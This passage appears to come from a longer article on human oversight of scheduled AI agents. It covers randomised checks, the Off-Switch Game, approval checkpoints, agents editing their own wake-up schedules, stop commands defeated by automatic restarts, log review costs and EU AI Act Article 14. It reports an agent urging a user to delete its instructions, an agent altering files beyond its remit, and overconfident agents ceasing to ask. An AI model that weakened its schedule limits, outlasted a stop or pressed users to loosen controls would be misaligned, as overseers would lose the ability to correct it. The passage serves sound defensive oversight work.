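Letta Code, one of the projects in Feng and colleagues' study, keeps a list of future runs with the time and instructions for each. Its standing instructions tell the model to schedule a run for any commitment that extends beyond the current run. Anyone who can read the list could see what the agent plans to do and when, although each run can add entries.

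### Checking at random times

Anyone who learns a fixed schedule also learns when the agent isn't checking. If a security agent inspects a server on the hour, an intruder who needs ten minutes can start at one minute past. Checking at random times makes this harder, and the operator can still control the total number of checks.

The next table compares four schedules that average 24 checks a day. The last two columns give the chance that a check catches a ten-minute intrusion by someone who knows the rule and chooses the best moment.

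| Schedule | Checks a day | Average wait for an event | Intruder can't see the checks | Intruder sees every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the hour | 24 | 30 minutes | 0% | 0% |
| One random moment in each hour | 24 | 35 minutes | 16% | 0%, after an early check in the hour |
| 24 random moments in the day | 24 | 58 minutes | 15% | 0%, after the 24th check |
| Equally likely at every moment | Usually 15 to 34 | 60 minutes | 15% | 15% |

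One random check in each hour keeps the daily total exact and adds only five minutes to the average wait. But an intruder who sees a check at ten past knows there won't be another until the next hour. Any schedule with an exact daily total has this weakness, since someone who counts the checks can tell when none are left for the day. If a check is equally likely at every moment, past checks don't help an intruder predict the next one. The daily total then varies, but the total over 30 days will usually be within about 7 percent of 720, and a token bucket can enforce a maximum.

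If a program generates an agent's random check times from a secret number, an overseer who has the same number can list those times in advance. Random times are of little use to an inbox assistant unless someone might time messages to avoid its checks.

### When a confident agent stops asking

An overseer may also rely on the agent to ask before it acts. An agent that follows the value-of-computation rule asks only when the answer is worth the interruption. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analysed how much the answer is worth.

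In their game, a robot can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person either lets it proceed or switches it off. The action is worth *U* to the person, and switching off is worth zero. The robot wants the best result for the person but is unsure of *U*. If the person always chooses correctly, then waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, gains

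Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] × Pr(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × Pr(*U* < 0) }

This generalizes the inbox formula for a perfect check. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ above zero and standard deviation σ. Without the option to ask, it would act, so asking gains the harm that the person prevents:

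Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ)

φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and Φ(−μ/σ) is the probability that the action is harmful. In the next table, μ is 1 and the penalty for asking is 0.01.

| Standard deviation | Chance that the action is harmful | Gain from asking | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.58 | 4% | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | −0.006 |

The agent asks when the standard deviation is 1 but not when it is 0.5. As it learns what its user wants, its uncertainty shrinks and it stops asking, which is reasonable if its confidence is justified. But an agent that believes the standard deviation is 0.5 when it is really 1 also stops asking. It then does harm in 16 percent of cases instead of the 2 percent it expects, and it no longer gets the answers that might correct its mistake.

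Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct. But an agent made less confident than the evidence warrants does less useful work. In their simulations, this loss grew when the agent had more actions to choose from.

The result also depends on the shape of the distribution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) derives a solution for any distribution and argues that assuming a bell curve is typically unrealistic. For example, suppose an action gains 1.05 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 3.97 in the other. The mean is still 1 and the standard deviation is still 0.5, but asking gains 0.04, about nine times as much as under the bell curve. An agent that assumes a bell curve would therefore ask too seldom about actions that rarely go wrong but do serious harm when they do.

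People make mistakes too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. If the agent's estimate of an action's value has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the person is equally likely to answer wrongly whatever the stakes, asking isn't worthwhile when more than 7 percent of answers are wrong, even if it takes no time or effort. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit is 0.4 percent.

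### Checkpoints that ignore confidence

A fixed checkpoint requires the agent to ask before certain actions, however confident it is. In the example, a checkpoint loses 0.006 each time if the agent's confidence is justified and gains 0.073 if the true standard deviation is 1, so it is worthwhile if the confidence is mistaken in more than about 7 percent of cases.

The overseer can find this out without being asked every time. Suppose the agent asks about a random tenth of the actions it would otherwise take without asking. The overseer should expect to refuse about 2 of every 100 such requests if the agent's confidence is justified, and about 16 if the true standard deviation is 1. A hundred requests would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases.

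Someone who approves dozens of routine requests may stop reading them and so answer more of them wrongly. An overseer can instead require approval only for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse. One participant in Feng and colleagues' study let her agent choose a takeaway meal freely but made it ask before placing the order. This approach also suits the people in Oh and colleagues' study, who minded unauthorised actions more than needless questions.

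### Who may change the schedule

An agent allowed to edit its own schedule may also be able to weaken its overseer's controls. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents work for hours on open-ended problems in mathematics and computing. The agents choose what to try and when to submit a solution for scoring. In tests, a single agent matched or beat three methods with more rigid search procedures on all 11 tasks, typically with 5 to 20 submissions instead of 60 to 100. This suggests that letting an agent time its own checks can be useful, although the agents controlled much more than timing.

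CORAL's heartbeats are reminders that interrupt an agent's work. By default, an agent receives one to reflect after every scored attempt, one to organise shared notes after every ten attempts across all agents, and one to change direction after five attempts without improvement. Agents can change how often these come and add their own. Of these three, they can delete only the reminder to change direction, which an agent pursuing a bad idea may need most.

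A ban on deletion is also weak if an agent can make the interval as long as it likes. A reminder set to appear after every million attempts is effectively deleted, so a protected reminder needs a maximum interval too. CORAL keeps the settings in a shared folder that agents can reach with ordinary file tools, but keeps the program that scores their work in a private folder. An overseer who wants firm limits on the schedule should protect the settings as carefully as CORAL protects the scoring program. Qu and colleagues don't measure how the agents' changes to their heartbeats affected the results.

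Feng and colleagues found that whether a limit holds depends on whether it is enforced by code or by an instruction to the model. In the assistant Sentient, code holds back notifications during quiet hours. Another assistant, GAIA, tells the model to stop without notifying the user if a background run started by mistake, but no code enforces this. A companion add-on called dylan-heartbeat sends whatever the model writes to the user's phone unless the model outputs a specific marker for silence. Users can't tell from the conversation alone which of these arrangements is in place.

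People can also loosen limits because the agent asks them to. One participant deleted much of her agent's standing instructions at its "strong suggestion". Another restricted her agent to read-only access, but only after it had altered files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. A safer arrangement lets the agent choose times within a range that only the overseer can change, and has software record every request to widen that range.

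### Making a stop last

A sleeping agent can't read a message telling it to stop, so a stop command should go to the software that wakes it. That software also has to cancel future wake-ups and end any sub-agents and background programs. Otherwise, programs like the file monitors in *Agents of Chaos* could keep running after the agent that started them has stopped.

Automatic restarts also complicate oversight. CORAL's manager program detects an agent's unexpected exit within five seconds and restarts the agent. This is useful after a crash, but if an operator shut down only the agent's process, the manager would probably restart it. CORAL's stop command avoids this by ending the manager as well. The manager also restarts an agent that has used its 200 permitted turns, so that limit applies to one session and not to the agent's total work.

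An overseer should test the stop command before relying on it. If the agent's longest permitted delay is one hour, the test should last more than an hour, since a shorter one could end before a pending wake-up occurs.

### Logs and the time to read them

A useful log records what started each run, when it was due and when it began, what the agent read and changed, what the run cost, and who set the next wake-up. Ordinary software should write these entries so the log doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

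People have limited time to read logs. Suppose reading the record of one run takes two minutes. At the best interval for the inbox example, reviewing all 15 or 16 daily runs takes about half an hour. If the reviewer's time is worth $30 an hour, each review costs $1, ten times as much as the check itself, and the assistant's total daily cost rises from $3.10 to about $18.60. Including the review in the cost of each check lengthens the best interval to about five hours and lowers the total to $10.30 a day.

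Cheaper computation makes oversight harder because it justifies more checks. Two more years of falling prices would justify about 200 checks a day, and reading about every run would take nearly seven hours. Several agents working together can also produce more than anyone will read. In one of CORAL's tests, four agents made 596 attempts, which would take about 20 hours to review at two minutes each. CORAL provides a dashboard with scores, recent activity and each agent's conversation log, which helps a person decide what to review.

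The overseer of the inbox assistant could read the log of every run that led to an action and a random one in 20 of the others. That would be about three runs a day, which would take less than six minutes in total. As with a filter, the random sample is needed to find runs in which the agent wrongly did nothing. Reading logs afterwards can't prevent harm, so irreversible actions still need approval beforehand.

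Feng and colleagues' interviews show how some people oversee their agents. Seven of the ten participants had set up scheduled wake-ups, and nine had agents that could message them first and act on files, services or devices. One participant reviewed routine activity afterwards. Another connected an email tool partly so that she wouldn't have to read her agent's letters to its pen pals. A third rarely interfered with what her agent wrote, but asked it to delete a forum post that revealed her occupation. These habits may not be typical, because the participants were all women recruited from one social media platform, and most regarded their agent as a romantic partner.

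The researchers conclude that users don't need to read everything an agent writes, but should always be able to inspect and correct its records about them and its actions that affect other people, such as public posts, messages and purchases.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, whose requirements don't yet apply, covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An inbox assistant would usually fall outside it, but could be covered if it sorted job applications.

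Providers will have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor its operation, detect unexpected behaviour, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure. Other parts of the Act require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and require the organisations using them to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

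Article 14 addresses stopping more directly than the other three tests. It doesn't require an agent to announce its next run or limit its computation, but monitoring for unexpected behaviour is difficult without knowing when the agent should run and how much computation it normally uses. It also doesn't specify how often a person must check the agent, or whether someone must be available when it runs at night. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so an agent that sets its own schedule may need more oversight than one that runs at fixed times.
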